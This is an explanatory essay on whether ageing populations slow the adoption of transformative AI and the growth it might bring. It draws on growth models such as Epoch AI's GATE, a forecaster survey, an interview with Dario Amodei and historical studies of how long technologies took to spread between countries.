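# Does a Population's Age Structure Limit How Fast Transformative AI Spreads?

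## What would it mean for a population's age to limit the spread of AI?

Transformative AI means AI that could change the economy about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Some forecasters expect it to arrive soon and economic output to grow very fast once it does. Meanwhile, most populations are getting older. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Global Older Adult Population Projected to Nearly Double by 2060* (2026), the share of the world's population aged 65 and over will rise from 10.5 percent in 2025 to 19.6 percent in 2060.

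People, firms and governments have to adopt a technology before it can raise output, and older people have often adopted new technologies later than younger people. An ageing country might therefore benefit less from AI, or benefit later. It could also benefit more, or sooner, because a country short of workers has more reason to automate. Economists have studied both possibilities, mostly with earlier technologies such as computers and industrial robots.

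### Capability, diffusion and output

Capability is what AI systems can do when given a task. Diffusion is the spread of a technology through people, firms and countries. Output is the value of the goods and services an economy produces in a year, measured as gross domestic product (GDP).

An AI system's capability, diffusion and effects can change separately. Suppose a system can read chest X-rays as accurately as a good radiologist. Its diffusion depends on how many hospitals have bought it and how many of their scans go through it. If every hospital uses it on every scan but still has a radiologist re-read each one, diffusion is complete and the number of patients treated hardly changes.

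Economists measure two parts of diffusion separately. The adoption lag is the number of years between a technology's invention and its first use in a country. Intensity of use is how much people and firms use the technology once it arrives. A country can have a short lag but low intensity if a few firms adopt the technology early and no one else does.

A takeoff in output is a rapid, sustained rise in economic growth caused by AI. Forecasters often use growth of 30 percent a year as the threshold. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) lists several growth forecasts. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects growth to reach that rate by the end of the decade, while other forecasters on the list expect modest gains.

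Rich countries have grown by about 2 percent a year and the world as a whole by about 3 percent. Output doubles in 35 years at 2 percent growth and in under three years at 30 percent.

AI capabilities could improve rapidly without raising economic output. The same paper quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, as expecting growth to stay at 5 percent a year until AI suddenly kills everyone.

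Slower diffusion spreads the same total gain over more years, which lowers annual growth. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) considers a case in which AI never adds more than nine times the existing input to any task. Full automation then raises world output about tenfold at most. If that rise takes nine years, growth averages 29 percent a year. Over thirty years it averages 8 percent, and over a century 2.3 percent, about what rich countries have already experienced.

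### How old a population is

Age structure is the share of a population or workforce in each age group. The simplest of three common measures is the share of people aged 65 and over. The U.S. Census Bureau's figures for 2025 are 29.7 percent in Japan and 18.9 percent in the United States, while PRB's *Percent of Population Ages 65 and Older* lists 3 percent for Nigeria. The other two measures are the median age, which divides a population into a younger and an older half, and the old-age dependency ratio, which is the number of people aged 65 and over per 100 people aged 15 to 64.

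The table shows the CIA World Factbook's estimates for 2024, with a column for children, who are the workers of the next fifteen years.

| Country | Median age | Aged 65 and over, per 100 aged 15–64 | Under 15, per 100 aged 15–64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 49.9 | 50.4 | 20.8 |
| South Korea | 45.5 | 28.4 | 15.2 |
| United States | 38.9 | 28.4 | 27.0 |
| India | 29.8 | 9.9 | 35.6 |
| Nigeria | 19.3 | 6.0 | 71.9 |

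South Korea and the United States have the same old-age ratio, but the median South Korean is more than six years older. South Korea has few children and a large middle-aged generation that will soon pass 65. Its ratio is projected to rise from 29.5 in 2025 to 81.6 in 2060, according to the Financial News report *South Korea to Become World's Oldest Country by 2060* (2026). The American ratio is rising more slowly, from 19 in 1990 to 25 in 2020 and a projected 36 in 2050, according to *AI and the Future of Work in an Aging Economy* (Pizzinelli and Tavares, 2025).

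The last column relates to how quickly a workforce renews itself. Everyone now under 15 will reach working age within fifteen years. These children equal 72 percent of the current working-age population in Nigeria and 15 percent in South Korea. If a technology spread mainly through new entrants to the workforce, South Korea would have far fewer of them relative to its working-age population.

As Our World in Data's *Old-age dependency ratio* (2024) notes, the old-age ratio does not count who is actually working, since many people under 65 have no job and many over 65 do. The OECD's *Demographic old-age to working-age ratio* starts working age at 20 instead of 15, which leaves out most pupils but does not solve the problem. The ratio is a fair guide to how scarce workers are becoming but a poor guide to how old the workers are, because a country with early retirement can have many pensioners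 and a fairly young workforce.

### How age could slow adoption, or speed it up

Learning a new tool takes time and leads to mistakes at first, while the benefit comes over the rest of a career, which may be 35 years for a worker of 30 and three for a worker of 62. How much workers lose by switching also depends on skill specificity, which is how far the skills a technology rewards differ from those of incumbent workers, the people already in the workforce when it arrives. A bookkeeper with 25 years of spreadsheet experience loses little if AI works inside the spreadsheet, but a good deal if her firm stops using spreadsheets.

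Pizzinelli and Tavares, two economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), found in American survey data from 2010 to 2019 that workers aged 55 to 69 also changed employer, industry and occupation less often than younger workers. Young college-educated workers without a job took just under three months on average to find one, and older ones took about two months longer. If AI makes some firms grow and others shrink, an older workforce will take longer to move between them. But low mobility doesn't necessarily mean low use of AI. They also found that a larger share of older workers than of younger ones already had jobs in which AI is likely to help the worker.

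Firms have to reorganise before they benefit from a new tool. This is easier for new firms, which have no old arrangement to undo. *Aging Economies and AI Adoption* (Nguyen, 2026) cites research by Engbom which found that ageing slows the founding of firms and the movement of workers between them. An older economy would then depend more on long-established firms and on managers who built the current way of working.

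Customers may also slow the spread of AI. Someone who has used the same bank branch for forty years may see no reason to try an automated adviser, however good it is. Nguyen also cites work by Lehr that links ageing to less research and patenting, because demand for new inventions is weaker.

An older population could also slow the spread of AI through politics. Laws and professional rules determine whether an AI system may prescribe a drug or sign off a set of accounts. Older voters and senior professionals may have more to lose if those rules change, and there may be enough of them to block the change. Half of Japan's population is over 49, and the median voter is older still because children cannot vote.

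Ageing can also speed adoption by making labour scarce. A care home that cannot fill its night shift has a stronger reason to buy monitoring software than one with ten applicants for every post. Nguyen's study of 89,380 firms in 144 countries found that having ten more older people per 100 of working age was associated with an increase of about 0.6 percentage points in a firm's chance of adopting AI or automation, compared with an average chance of 1.9 percent.

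Both effects can operate in the same country, even in the same firm. A manufacturer short of welders may buy robots while its long-serving office staff ignore a new chatbot. So a finding about robots may not hold for software that each worker has to learn to use.

### When a limit binds

A binding limit is one whose removal would by itself make output grow faster. If a bakery's bakers can shape 120 loaves an hour, its oven can bake 100, and its one shop assistant can sell 80, the bakery sells 80 loaves an hour. A second oven would not raise sales, but a second assistant would raise them to 100, at which point the oven becomes the binding limit.

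The shop assistant is a weak link, a slow part that holds down the total because the fast parts cannot replace it. This holds only if the assistant cannot be replaced. If the owner installs a self-service till, the assistant's speed stops mattering.

Age would limit the spread of AI if firms had the electricity, regulatory permission and reliable systems they needed, and were held up only by staff who had not yet learned to use the tools. If a firm still lacked any of the first three, it would wait just as long with a workforce twenty years younger, even if older workers were slower to learn AI. Age would stop being a limit if AI could do the whole job without staff having to learn much.

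Ageing also slows growth in a way unrelated to AI, by shrinking the middle-aged part of the workforce. Nguyen cites estimates that this lowers growth by a few tenths of a percentage point a year. That loss is serious for a country growing at 2 percent, but it could not by itself prevent growth of 30 percent. Age could therefore hold back a takeoff only by slowing adoption.

### Growing older and being born earlier

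Suppose a survey finds that 60 percent of 30-year-old workers use AI, but only 30 percent of 60-year-old workers do. An age effect or a cohort effect could explain the gap. An age effect is a change that comes with growing older, such as slower learning or having fewer years left to profit from a new skill. A cohort effect is a difference between generations. For example, people born in 1966, unlike those born in 1996, finished school before the web existed.

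If the gap between younger and older workers is entirely an age effect, today's 30-year-olds will fall behind as they age, and an older country will always be slower to adopt new tools. If it is entirely a cohort effect, the gap will close as older workers retire and younger ones replace them, even if nobody changes their habits. Economists call this cohort replacement.

A single survey can't be used to separate the effect of age from the effect of birth year, because everyone in it who is 60 was born at about the same time. Following one generation over many years helps, but the technology also improves over those years, so a rise in use may come from better tools rather than from any change in the people. Pizzinelli and Tavares tracked the jobs of American birth cohorts across several decades of automation and computerisation. They concluded that today's younger workers may have quite different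 jobs in old age from those older workers have now.

Even some age effects can change. Slower learning may be hard to change, but how many years people have left to work depends partly on pension rules. A 62-year-old worker who expects to retire at 68 instead of 65 has twice as long to benefit from a new skill.

A temporary delay can still be long. If cohort replacement takes thirty years, the delay from older workers adopting AI slowly will eventually end, but far too late for a forecast of 30 percent growth by the end of the decade to come true.

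### What the evidence has to answer

Comparing old countries with young ones will not show whether age changes the speed of adoption, because old countries are mostly rich. High-income countries had 30.3 people aged 65 and over per 100 of working age in 2024, according to World Bank figures on FRED (2025), the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. Low-income countries had 5.9 in 2025, according to FRED's *Age Dependency Ratio* (2026). Rich countries have better internet connections and more large firms, and would probably adopt AI sooner at any age. Part of any gap between countries is therefore a composition effect, meaning that it comes from their different mixes of people or firms. A fair test would compare people, firms or countries that differ in age but have similar income, education and industry.

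The effect of a slower spread on output depends on the length of the delay. The tenfold rise in output would bring annual growth of 29 percent if it took nine years. If an ageing workforce delayed it by one year, growth would average 26 percent, and few people would notice the difference. A six-year delay would lower the average to 17 percent, still faster than any large economy has sustained but well short of the 30 percent mark for a takeoff. Either delay would matter only if age were the binding limit, not if firms were already waiting for something else.

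## What do forecasts of very fast growth assume about adoption?

Economists usually trace a country's output to labour, capital and ideas. Capital is the stock of machines, buildings and computers, and ideas are the designs and methods that make labour and capital more productive. A growing economy can buy more machines and fund more research, but it cannot use its extra income to increase the number of adults for about twenty years. Forecasts of 30 percent growth start from the claim that AI would remove this limit on labour.

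In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, set out the argument for very fast growth and answer nine objections. They see about an even chance of annual growth above 30 percent this century if AI comes to do nearly all the work people now do.

### Why growth would accelerate

If a country built an exact copy of every factory and office and staffed the copies with a second workforce, its output would double. This would take no new ideas, because the copies could use the same designs. If the country also found ways to double the productivity of every worker and machine, its output would be four times the original.

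This has not caused runaway growth, because more spending does not increase the number of workers. Suppose output grows by 10 percent in a year, and spending on machines and research grows by 10 percent with it. By Erdil and Besiroglu's figures, 10 percent more capital raises output by about 3 percent. They also use an estimate from the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues that ideas improve by about 0.32 percent for each 1 percent rise in research, which adds another 3.2 percent. Output therefore grows by about 6.2 percent, less than the initial 10 percent, so growth fades.

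If AI systems can do the work, the same spending buys 10 percent more AI workers as well as 10 percent more machines, and together they raise output by 10 percent. Better ideas still add 3.2 percent. Output grows by 13.2 percent, which pays for even more machines, AI workers and research, so growth is faster each round.

Growth accelerates in this way whenever *r* + *d* is greater than 1. Here *r* is the return on research, 0.32, and *d* is the percentage by which output rises when the economy has 1 percent more of everything it can build. If copying every factory and its workforce doubles output, *d* is 1. Shortages of land or energy would lower *d*, but growth would still accelerate if *d* stayed above 0.68.

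Growth could also reach 30 percent a year without any new ideas, if AI workers were cheap enough. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that, at 2023 prices, hardware with the computing speed of a human brain cost about $15,000. If that hardware could do one person's work, an economy that invested at least 20 percent of its output, as many Western countries have, would grow by 30 percent a year. But estimates of the brain's speed are very uncertain. If the brain were ten times faster than they assumed, each AI worker would cost $150,000, and the economy would have to invest everything it produced to grow that fast.

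### Where time enters the argument

In these equations, an AI worker adds to output as soon as it exists, without anyone having to find a use for it, reorganize an office around it or learn to trust it.

Erdil and Besiroglu allow for a delay between deciding to invest and having the new equipment, and conclude that delays of a few years reduce growth only slightly. But their equations give a larger effect when growth without a delay is close to 30 percent. If investment takes one year to move halfway to its new target, an economy that would otherwise grow at 30 percent grows at 23 percent. At two years, growth falls to 19 percent, and at five years to 15 percent. Their conclusion holds better for an economy that would grow at 60 percent without a delay, which still grows at 31 percent when investment takes two years to move halfway.

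They also consider whether AI might learn different kinds of work at very different times, such as office work early and plumbing decades later. If output rose ten-thousandfold over 80 years, growth would average about 12 percent a year. They think a gap that long is implausible, and that 30 to 40 years is the slowest likely case. With the same rise over 35 years, growth would average 30 percent a year. This objection concerns how soon AI can do each task, and doesn't address how soon firms use it once it can.

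Regulation is the objection to explosive growth that comes closest to slow adoption. Governments could keep AI out of courtrooms or require a person to supervise it in hospitals. Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance that regulation blocks explosive growth at between 10 and 33 percent. They cite the precedent of Britain, which from the 1780s banned skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machinery. Smugglers got both out of the country, and Parliament had abandoned the bans by the 1840s. The precedent supports their view that bans don't stop a very profitable technology from spreading between countries. It is weaker evidence about a rule that stops a hospital from using AI in its own wards, because breaking that rule doesn't involve smuggling anything across a border.

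None of the nine objections concerns the time that firms and workers need to learn to use AI that already works.

### GATE

Epoch AI later built a fuller model of the same process, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, which it describes in *GATE* (2025). Users choose assumptions on a website, and the model calculates how world output, investment and automation would change over the following decades.

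The model starts with compute, the amount of calculation that AI developers can do with their chips, adjusted for improvements in software. More compute lets AI do more tasks. Users set how much compute full automation would take and how far below that level automation begins to rise. If full automation takes 100,000 times as much compute as the level where automation begins to rise, each tenfold increase between those levels automates a fifth of the tasks that people did at the start.

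Once AI can do a task, "digital workers" join the people doing it. Their number equals the compute available for the task divided by the compute needed to do one person's share. The gains go into more consumption, ordinary capital, chips, and research on hardware and software, and the cycle repeats.

In GATE, adoption takes no time. Digital workers can take on a task in the same year that AI becomes able to do it, and they do so whenever using them is worth the cost. A single imaginary planner makes every decision for the whole world, aiming to make a typical household as well off as possible, so there are no separate firms that could adopt late.

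The model slows growth by making it more expensive to build quickly. At the default setting, expanding the stock of ordinary capital by 5 percent within a year adds 2.5 percent to the cost of the new capital, and doubling the stock adds 50 percent. The penalty for expanding compute quickly is steeper, because a chip factory takes roughly two years to build. An optional setting makes the planner unsure how much AI will be able to automate, which leads to more cautious investment, but it does not include uncertainty about whether customers will buy AI.

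GATE also assumes by default that workers whose tasks AI takes over move at once to tasks that AI cannot yet do. Users can switch to the opposite extreme, in which each worker can only ever do one task, which is more rigid than any real workforce, however old. Epoch AI reports that the choice typically makes only a modest difference to the path of output. If that is right, the lower job mobility of older workers would not do much to slow a takeoff, at least within GATE. Epoch AI lists as limitations that the model leaves out cases between these extremes, including retraining and job search, and laws that might reserve some tasks for lawyers or judges.

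### The case that organisations set the pace

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for their scepticism about AI forecasts, dispute the assumption that people adopt AI soon after it becomes capable. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) describes AI as a "normal" technology, like electricity and the internet. They accept that AI may transform the economy, but Narayanan argues that even transformative effects "will unfold slowly", according to the Berkman Klein Center's notice for a talk he gave at Harvard, also titled *AI as Normal Technology* (2025).

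*AI as Normal Technology* separates three stages that growth models tend to merge. Jotwell, a site where law professors review new work, illustrates them with legal research. Building a better language model is invention, turning it into a research tool for lawyers is innovation, and persuading law firms across the country to use the tool is diffusion. In slides of the same title, Narayanan also warns of a big gap between models and products, since a test of a model does not show whether a product built on it is useful.

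Narayanan and Kapoor object to the step in the growth argument where more compute leads directly to more output, as it does in GATE. They hold that a law firm, with its partners, clients, insurers and professional rules, has to come in between. The technology publisher O'Reilly summarised their position as the claim that the pace of adoption determines how fast change happens, and that economic, social and infrastructure factors hold adoption back.

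*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) also responds to the idea that AI will speed up its own development. It argues that many of the limits on AI lie outside AI systems, so an AI system cannot remove them by improving its own design. For example, a model that became ten times better at contract law overnight would still face the same clients and the same bar association.

In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the Substack writer oliviahelens questions Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison of AI with earlier technologies, accepting that its effects may come gradually at first but arguing that a gradual start does not make AI continuous with those technologies. Electricity could not show factory owners how to rearrange their machines, so if AI can help people adopt it, the delays seen in electrification will overstate how long AI adoption takes. Narayanan and Kapoor's position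 is strongest where adoption needs someone else's permission, and weaker where the obstacle is a lack of knowledge that a capable AI system could supply.

### Is slow diffusion an excuse?

In February 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, this question. In the interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei said he was 90 percent confident that AI would amount to "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years, and that his hunch was one to two years.

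Patel suggested that "diffusion is cope," meaning that people blame slow adoption when the real trouble is that the model cannot do the job. His main reason was that AI should be easier to hire than a person. A new AI system can read a company's messages and files in minutes and share what it learns with every other copy. Hiring a person carries the risk of choosing badly, but an employer that has tested one AI model can hire as many identical copies as it likes. Companies still hire people despite these difficulties, and pay them more than $50 trillion a year in wages. Patel argued that companies would already be switching to AI if it could do the same work.

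He also drew on his own experience. For years he had tried to use language models for simple text tasks, such as finding the best clips in a transcript. Their work was perhaps a seven out of ten, and he could not coach them over months as he would an employee, so he still hired people.

Amodei replied that delays in diffusion are real, even though some people use the word to dismiss AI. His example was Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, which start-ups adopted many months before large companies did, although developers at both can set it up equally easily. At a large company, lawyers and security staff have to approve it, and senior managers have to justify spending perhaps $50 million, explain the decision to the managers below them and plan how to introduce it to 3,000 developers.

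He still expected AI to spread faster than any previous technology, though with limits. Anthropic's revenue had risen from $100 million to $1 billion during 2024 and to $9–10 billion during 2025. He thought trillions of dollars in revenue might follow one or two years after a "country of geniuses" arrives. He thought it could possibly take five years, but doubted it would.

The Claude Code comparison is the better evidence that diffusion matters. Every customer was offered the same product, so missing capability can't explain why some bought it later than others, unless it was less useful in large companies' older and more tangled software. The evidence comes from Amodei, whose company sells the product, but he has no obvious reason to exaggerate the delay, which was a matter of months. He and Patel disagreed less than the word "cope" suggests, because Patel's argument applies to a different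 product, an AI system that could take over a whole job, and Amodei agreed that nobody had built one yet.

Amodei also described how slow adoption could hold back AI itself. Anthropic has to order data centres a year or two before it needs them. If it ordered $1 trillion of compute a year expecting $1 trillion in revenue, and revenue came to $800 billion, it would go bankrupt. So it buys less than it would if it were sure of its customers. In the growth argument, output pays for the next round of AI, and uncertainty about when customers will be ready makes that round smaller.

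None of the obstacles Amodei lists depends on the age of a company's staff. Legal review, for example, takes the same time whether employees are young or old.

### What forecasters expect

The largest recent survey on the question found little expectation of explosive growth. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper, asked economists, AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) about the American economy. Most took part between October 2025 and February 2026.

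Participants gave an overall forecast and then separate forecasts for slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, writes prize-quality books and runs robots that can help in any home or factory. It does all this as cheaply and reliably as people. The researchers told participants that the scenarios described what AI could do, and that regulation, social norms or practical difficulties might delay its use.

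The table gives each group's median forecast of annual growth in GDP.

| Group | Overall forecast, 2045–49 | If progress is rapid, 2025–29 | If progress is rapid, 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance. Their median forecast was 3.5 percent growth if it happened and the economy then had two decades to adjust. At that rate output doubles in 20 years, compared with 28 years at 2.5 percent. The median economist thought there was a one in ten chance of growth above 7 percent, which is still far below 30 percent. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has forecast growth of 3 to 5 percent, so not everyone at AI companies expects explosive growth.

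Economists most often cited slow and uneven diffusion to explain why such capable AI would add so little, noting that electrification, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also said that an ageing population, trade wars and falling immigration could offset the gains from AI. Ageing would do this directly, by reducing the number of workers. The economists were not asked whether older workers take longer to adopt AI.

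The survey is better evidence of how economists reason than of what will happen. Only 147 of the 4,866 experts whom Karger and colleagues invited completed it, and the economists who did were younger and less experienced than those who did not. Adjusting the economists' results for experience and region changed them little. Because the survey asked about capability and growth separately, the researchers could also measure the sources of disagreement. Most of the disagreement about growth in 2050 came from different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less came from different views of how soon it would arrive.

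### Where age would enter

Neither the equations in Erdil and Besiroglu's *Explosive growth from AI automation* nor GATE includes the age of the population, so both treat a 25-year-old and a 64-year-old as the same worker. GATE starts with 3.6 billion workers and increases their number by 0.25 percent a year unless the user chooses another rate. Changing that rate would capture a shrinking workforce, but it would not make anyone slower to use AI.

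GATE has no parameter for the lag, τ, between the year AI can do a task and the year firms start using it for that task, which in effect sets τ to zero. With a lag of five years, the share of tasks firms give to AI in 2040 would be the share AI could do in 2035. If older workforces take longer to adopt AI, τ would be higher in Japan than in India, and higher in a firm of 55-year-olds than in a firm of 30-year-olds.

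The effect on growth would depend on how τ varied across firms. If every firm in the world adopted AI exactly five years late, output would take off about five years later and then rise almost as steeply. Growth would be slower if some firms adopted at once and others took decades, because the gains would arrive gradually. A tenfold rise in output over nine years averages close to 30 percent growth a year, so an ageing workforce could prevent a takeoff of that size only by helping to spread adoption over a longer period.

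## How long did earlier technologies take to spread between countries?

Estimates of the adoption lag for earlier technologies give some idea of how large τ has been. The adoption lag is similar to τ and is counted from a technology's invention. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated an average lag of 45 years for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries.

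If AI took that long to reach the average country, growth of 30 percent a year would be impossible for decades, whatever the age of the workforce. But this average covers technologies from steamships to the internet, and what it means depends on how the two economists dated the start and end of the wait.

### Dating a technology's arrival

Records rarely show the year a country first used a technology. They more often show how much of it the country had later, such as the tonnage of its steamships or the number of its telephones. Comin and Hobijn worked backwards from these figures to estimate the year of first use.

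They relied on the fact that the use of a new technology usually grows fastest soon after it arrives and then slows down. In simplified form, their equation is:

log of use = *a* + *b* × *t* + *c* × ln(*t* − *T*)

Here *t* is the current year and *T* is the year the technology arrived. The height of the curve, *a*, differs between countries, while *b* and *c* are the same in every country. The full equation also adjusts for the size of the economy and income per person, because richer countries buy more of most things.

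The last term raises annual growth by *c* divided by the number of years since the technology arrived. If *c* is 1, the term adds about 10 percentage points ten years after arrival and 2 points after fifty years. So if use in 1950 was growing 10 points faster than the trend in one country and 2 points faster in another, the technology reached the first country in about 1940 and the second in about 1900.

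Comin and Hobijn's 2008 draft of *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* illustrates its method with steam and motor ships. It measures lags from 1788, the year of the first American steamboat patent. The estimated arrival dates are 1813 for the United States (a lag of 25 years), 1868 for Argentina (80 years), 1901 for Japan (113 years) and 1959 for Nigeria (171 years). If the arrival date were the only difference, Argentina's diffusion curve would be the American one shifted 55 years later.

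A country that uses a technology less intensively also has a lower curve, and waiting longer doesn't close the gap. Ships reached Japan 33 years after they reached Argentina, so Japan's curve begins further to the right, but it sits higher because Japan used more ships of each generation. Comin and Hobijn cite Gregory Clark's research on the cotton industry, which found that intensity was the main difference between India and Massachusetts in the nineteenth century. Both had mechanical spindles, but Indian mills got less out of them.

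In the draft, the method gave impossible results for nearly a third of the 1,278 pairs of countries and technologies, dating the technology's arrival to more than ten years before its invention. Some records were too noisy, some began long after the technology had arrived, and wars or the end of colonial rule had disrupted others. Comin and Hobijn left these pairs out. They suspect that missing records for older technologies make the lags of poor countries look shorter than they were.

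### Earlier arrival, less intense use

Newer technologies have spread between countries much faster than older ones. Half of the countries in the draft's sample waited about a century or more for steamships and railways, but less than 15 years for personal computers and the internet. The average lag between invention and adoption was 4.3 years shorter for each decade later that a technology was invented. This trend was about as steep before 1950 as after it, so it did not begin with computers.

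Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, extended the method to 25 technologies in 139 countries and measured both shifts in the curve. They compared 17 "Western" countries, including Japan, with the rest of the world. The average lag was 42 years.

Trend lines imply that a technology from 1820 took about 37 years to reach a typical Western country and 79 years to reach a typical country elsewhere. For a technology from 1970, the figures are about 12 and 16 years, so the gap shrank from about 42 years to four.

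The gap in intensity grew. By the same kind of calculation, countries outside the West used a technology from 1820 about 55 percent as intensively as Western countries did, and one from 1970 only about 26 percent as intensively. The trend line explains only about a tenth of the variation in intensity outside the West, but the gap also widened in every alternative version Comin and Mestieri tried, including one that let the curves bend differently in each country.

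How intensively a country uses technology matters a great deal for its income. In 1820 average income in Western countries was 1.9 times the average elsewhere, and by 2000 it was 7.2 times. When Comin and Mestieri put their estimates into a growth model, the model reproduced about three-quarters of this widening. Late arrival of technologies explained much of the widening in the nineteenth century, and low intensity of use explained it in the twentieth. If AI follows the later pattern, how much a country uses AI will matter more for its output than when AI arrives.

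### The most recent technologies

*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) updates these estimates. The study, by economists at the World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency, covers 31 technologies in 139 countries, adding mobile networks, electric cars, and solar and wind power. The average lag was 41 years. Developing economies used technologies about 53 percent as intensively as advanced ones, or 44 percent in a separate calculation.

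The table shows some of their estimates. An intensity of 50 means that use was half as intense as in advanced economies.

| Technology | Clock starts | Average lag in years | Intensity of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 | 62 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 | 28 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 | 24 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 | 81 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 | 76 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 50 |
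| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 44 |
| 3G mobile networks | 2001 | 7 | 98 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 | 135 |

The figures for mobile networks suggest that the gap in intensity has begun to close. Fink and colleagues see them as evidence of leapfrogging, in which poor countries skip an older technology, here the fixed telephone line, and go straight to a newer one. Ten years earlier, Comin (2016) had called the potential for leapfrogging "over-hyped" in *The Evolution of Technology Diffusion and the Great Divergence*, because poor countries struggled to use new technologies as intensively as rich ones.

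The new figures don't settle the disagreement, because the 2G, 3G and 4G data cover everyone who lives within reach of a network, whether or not they use it. These are the only technologies in the study that date from after 1990, so all the evidence of closing gaps comes from coverage. For the internet and personal computers, intensity was still about half the level in advanced economies.

The lags also depend on the starting dates. Fink and colleagues measure the lag for 4G from the first commercial service, in Norway, but they measure solar power from a cell made at Bell Labs and electric cars from a General Motors prototype, decades before either was cheap enough for most buyers. If they had measured 4G from the first laboratory work, its lag would be longer than two years. Part of the apparent speed-up may therefore come from choosing later starting points for newer technologies.

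### What predicts the lags, and whether age does

None of these studies tested whether a country's age structure affects its lag. Comin and Hobijn left the causes of lags to later research, and Comin and Mestieri did not try to explain why intensity diverged.

Comin and Hobijn's results limit how much age could explain. In their draft, differences between technologies accounted for 54 percent of the variation in adoption lags, and lasting differences between countries accounted for 18 percent. Another 11 percent could be due to either, and the rest was unexplained. The differences between countries include income, schooling, government and geography as well as age. But countries grow older over time, so a lasting difference between countries captures age only roughly. The calculation also covers only when a technology arrives, and age may have more effect on how intensively it is used.

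The slowest adopters have usually been young countries. Fink and colleagues found that Africa adopted most technologies 10 to 50 years or more after the global average. Comin and Hobijn estimate that passenger aviation reached sub-Saharan Africa 22 years later than the average country, and the telegraph 30 years later. In the steamship example, Nigeria, with a median age of 19, was the last of the four countries to adopt them.

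This doesn't show that youth slows adoption, because young countries are also mostly poor. Other factors, such as colonial rule, also matter. Nigeria's estimated arrival date for steamships is 1959, the year before it became independent from Britain, and a British colony had little chance to build its own merchant fleet, whatever the age of its population.

Some countries have caught up quickly as they grew richer. Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan often adopted technologies invented before 1950 later than sub-Saharan Africa did. Income per person in these four economies then grew by about 6 percent a year between 1960 and 1995, and they adopted technologies invented since 1950 about as fast as rich OECD countries did.

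Lags have shortened over two centuries in which most populations have grown older. If ageing slowed the arrival of technologies, other changes more than offset it.

*ICT Use in the Developing World* (Chinn and Fairlie, 2010) uses data on personal computers and the internet in 161 countries to compare younger and older populations while holding income constant. It estimates how the number of computers per 100 people between 2002 and 2004 varied with income, schooling, telephone lines, the quality of legal institutions and the shares of children and older people in the population.

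Income was the largest factor in how many computers a country had per person. Each extra $1,000 of income per person was associated with 1.7 more computers per 100 people, and each extra year of schooling with about 1.5 more. Rich countries had 47 more computers per 100 people than developing ones, and income differences accounted for 44 of them. Income was also the largest factor in internet adoption, followed by the quality of legal institutions. Countries that adopted one technology early have tended to adopt its successor early too.

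With income held constant, countries with more children had more computers, perhaps because families bought them for schoolwork. Countries with more older people had fewer. If ten more people in every 100 were 65 or over instead of working age, a country was estimated to have about six fewer computers per 100 people, roughly the same effect as being $3,800 poorer per person. But the data were consistent with anything from 15 fewer computers to two more.

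Chinn and Fairlie calculated that young populations narrowed the gap in computers between developing and rich countries. If developing countries had had as few children as rich ones, the gap would have been about eight points wider. If they had also had as many older people, it would have widened by a similar amount again, though that figure rests on an imprecise estimate.

The share of older people made no consistent difference to internet use. *The Determinants of the Global Digital Divide*, an earlier study by the same economists (Chinn and Fairlie, 2007), also found that old age mattered less for internet use than for computer use. The internet cost less to try, and many people in poorer countries could use it in an internet café without buying a computer.

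Chinn and Fairlie also looked at how fast countries approached the level of use predicted by their income and other characteristics. Countries closed about half the gap in 11 to 17 years for computers and in seven to eight years for the internet. The share of older people had no detectable effect on this speed, but with at most 82 observations, the test could easily have missed a modest effect.

The study is the most direct evidence here on age structure, and it suggests a small effect at most on arrival and a possible effect on the number of computers. It is weaker evidence about work, because a retired person without a computer lowers the national count without slowing any firm, while a 60-year-old clerk who avoids using the computer at work doesn't lower the count.

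### What the averages mean for AI

The choice of starting date matters even more for AI than for solar power. AI took more than 60 years to reach ordinary users if we count from the first neural networks in the 1950s, but it reached much of the world within weeks if we count from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Fink and colleagues report that the United States produced more than 70 percent of global traffic to generative AI at launch and about 25 percent a month later. By the middle of 2023, ChatGPT had about 500 million monthly users.

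τ starts when AI becomes able to do a task, but the historical lags start at invention, so they include the years engineers spent making a technology cheap and reliable. An average lag of 41 or 45 years therefore overstates τ, possibly by a lot. Electric cars had a lag of 37 years, but for most of that time drivers had good reasons not to buy one.

The averages also count every country equally, but growth in world output depends much more on the large, rich economies, which have usually adopted early. For a takeoff, the 12 years that a technology from 1970 took to reach a typical Western country is therefore a better guide than the average across all countries, and the shorter lags of the internet and mobile networks are better still.

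AI software can arrive faster than any technology in the table, because most of what it needs is already in place. A firm with an internet connection can start using a new model on the day of its release. This doesn't hold for countries where many people are still offline, or for AI that needs new equipment. A robot that can do a plumber's work would have to be built, shipped and maintained, so it might spread more like cars did.

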